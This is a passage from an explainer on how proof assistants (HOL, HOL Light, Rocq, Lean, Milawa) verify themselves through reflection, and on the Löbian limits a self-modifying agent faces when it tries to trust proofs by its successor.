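2. This is useful only if inner HOL has a model. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type μ is as large as a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from below, either by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. The members of μ can then serve as a universe of sets, from which they build the model.
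3. The symbols in φ have to mean the same thing inside the model as outside. A program proves this for each φ, starting with its smallest parts. For "the successor of x", it first matches up the symbol for "successor" and the variable x, and then the whole expression.
4. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model by soundness, and so φ is true outside it.

The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. It proves a separate reflection theorem for each φ, because no logic of this kind can define truth for all its own sentences. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar had already derived a model of HOL from a model of set theory, and that the new work derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

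The trust is one step deep, like PA+1's trust in PA. Outer HOL assumes a large cardinal, but proofs in inner HOL may not use that assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar explain that choosing a φ that begins "if μ is strongly inaccessible" does not avoid this restriction, because the automation would then require μ to be smaller than itself.

### Updates that can change the update mechanism

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted reflection for systems that replace themselves. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself.

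A simple solution is to keep the update mechanism fixed. The system accepts a new version only if its update mechanism and proof checker are unchanged and it comes with a proof that it is safe until the next update. The developers then need to establish only once that the checker is correct and its logic is sound. This is enough for many purposes, but no version can improve the checker.

To let updates change the mechanism too, Fallenstein and Kumar use a whole series of assumptions. Let L(t) state that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside another, with μ as the largest. Let Safe(t, v) state that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The initial version v0 installs a new version v only with a HOL proof of

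*for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).*

The developers can prove this same statement about v0.

1. Safe(0, v0) involves no updates, so ordinary program verification is enough.
2. Now assume L(t + 1), and suppose that v0 installs some version v. It must have had a proof of the statement above for v.
3. L(t + 1) provides a model of inner HOL in which L(t) is true. The theorem about v holds in this model, so Safe(t, v) is true.
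4. Since v0 is safe until it installs v, and v is then safe for t updates, Safe(t + 1, v0) is true.

So v0 passes its own test and could install an exact copy of itself. It could also install a version with a quite different update mechanism, if someone proved the statement for that version. The number t has the same role as κ. Moving to the next version uses up one large cardinal, but leaves one fewer update to account for.

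The developers still need L(t) to hold for every t to conclude that v0 is safe for any number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar note that it does in a model built in set theory with a *Mahlo cardinal*, which is a much stronger assumption but one that set theorists often use. Fallenstein and Kumar built the proof automation and left a working self-modifying system for later.

### What other proof assistants assume about themselves

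HOL Light passes every proof through a kernel of about 400 lines of code. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed but imperfect model of this kernel. The model left out the mechanisms for defining new constants and types, which Kumar and others added later.

In the first version of Harrison's verification, HOL proves the consistency of a weaker logic, HOL minus its axiom of infinity. The second version covers full HOL, but it has to assume that there is a set larger than the basic type of individuals and larger than the collection of all subsets of any smaller set. The first version needs no extra assumption because the weaker logic requires only finitely many individuals, so an infinite set such as the whole numbers already has both properties.

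Rocq (formerly Coq) treats a proof as a program, and its kernel checks the program's type. The MetaRocq project has verified a type checker for the core of Rocq inside Rocq. The verification assumes as an axiom that every well-typed program eventually finishes computing. If Rocq's logic is consistent, Rocq cannot prove this about its own logic, because the axiom implies consistency. A proof of a contradiction would be a well-typed program, so by the axiom it would finish computing, but its type is one that no final result can have.

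Lean is a proof assistant of the same family. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a checker for Lean, written in Lean, and proves parts of the kernel correct. Carneiro had earlier proved on paper that Lean is consistent if, for every n, set theory with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. In January 2026, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* still described the formal proof of Lean's soundness as unfinished.

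| Verification | What it covers | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison, first version | HOL without the axiom of infinity | None beyond HOL |
| Harrison, second version | HOL with the axiom of infinity | A set larger than the type of individuals and than all subsets of any smaller set |
| Fallenstein and Kumar, one step | Reflection for HOL | One strongly inaccessible cardinal |
| Fallenstein and Kumar, repeated updates | A system that replaces itself | t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals, for every t |
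| MetaRocq | A type checker for the core of Rocq | Every well-typed program finishes |
| Carneiro | Parts of Lean's kernel, with consistency proved on paper | The consistency of set theory with n inaccessible cardinals, for each n |

These projects guard against programming mistakes, but they give no new reason to believe the logic itself. Such mistakes are a more likely source of false theorems than a contradiction in set theory. Carneiro's work has already exposed one soundness bug in Lean, which the developers fixed. For a self-improving agent, too, a mistake in the successor's code is a more common danger than a false axiom.

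### Milawa, which never has to prove itself sound

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa can replace its entire proof checker. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe it, the replacement requires a proof that everything the new checker accepts was already provable according to the old one.

Suppose the old checker accepts only tiny steps, and the new one can rearrange a sum of a hundred terms in a single step. The proof shows how to expand each rearrangement into tiny steps. It doesn't show that the conclusions are true, so a faster checker for the same axioms would pass the test even if those axioms were false. An exact copy of the old checker passes trivially, so checkers can replace each other forever without using up any levels.

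Users who want *true* theorems still have to believe that the original theory is sound. They need this belief even to trust the replacements, since an unsound theory could prove the false claim that a bad checker accepts only what the old one could prove. In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL4, a separate proof assistant, to verify Milawa's soundness down to the machine code.

Amin's interpreter applies a similar test to program behavior. A change to its rules needs a Lean-checked proof that programs that already worked still give the same results. In Amin's example, someone proposes that a number in front of a list of arguments should multiply them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The interpreter accepts this, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The test itself can change, but only if the change passes another test one level up.

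### Why Milawa's test is not enough for an agent

A theorem prover only has to produce provable output, whereas an agent has to keep the reactor cool. Milawa's test corresponds to line 1 of the licensing argument, which states that the successor acts only on proofs. The agent also needs line 3, which lets it infer "this works" from "the successor has proved that this works".

A designer could add a rule that allows any successor which provably acts only on proofs in T. If T is sound, none of these successors will act on a proof of something false. But the agent would build them without checking what effects building them would have. Changing the reactor's controller might require switching off the cooling for an hour, and Milawa's test would not detect this. A separate rule for successors, like one for internal changes, may be easy to evade.

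Another proposal uses a single, weaker rule for every action. The agent performs an action if T proves that *T proves* that the action leads to G or D. If T is sound, this rule permits no bad actions, because anything that T proves to be provable really is provable. A parent with this rule can build a successor that uses the ordinary rule and searches for proofs for a limited time.

1. If the successor performs b, the code guarantees that T proves "if do(b), then G or D".
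2. Running the successor is a finite computation, so if it performs b, T also proves do(b).
3. T therefore proves "G or D". If the successor does nothing, T can check that too, and proves D.
4. The parent has shown in T that T proves "G or D", which is all its rule requires.

When the successor has the same rule as the parent, the parent knows only that T proves that T proves "G or D", which has one "T proves" too many. To remove the extra one, the parent would need "if T proves that T proves A, then T proves A". This is a reflection axiom for the sentence "T proves A", and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves "T proves A".

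A rule with three layers allows one more delegation, and a rule with a hundred layers allows about a hundred, so the layers run out just as levels do in a finite stack. Leaving the number of layers open doesn't help, because the parent would then have to infer "some number of layers is enough" from "T proves that some number of layers is enough", which again requires reflection.

The weaker demand can also make an agent much less safe. Suppose T is PA + ¬Con(PA), and the goal is that the reactor never overheats. With the ordinary rule, the agent is safe, because consistency is enough for this goal. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves everything, so the two-layer rule allows the agent to perform any action.

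### Cheaper proofs

Producing the proofs used to be a serious obstacle too. Amin argues that this has changed because language models can now propose a modification together with its proof, and only a small checker has to be trusted. This makes it easier for a parent to verify what its successor's code does, but a parent that reasons in T still cannot prove that T is sound.
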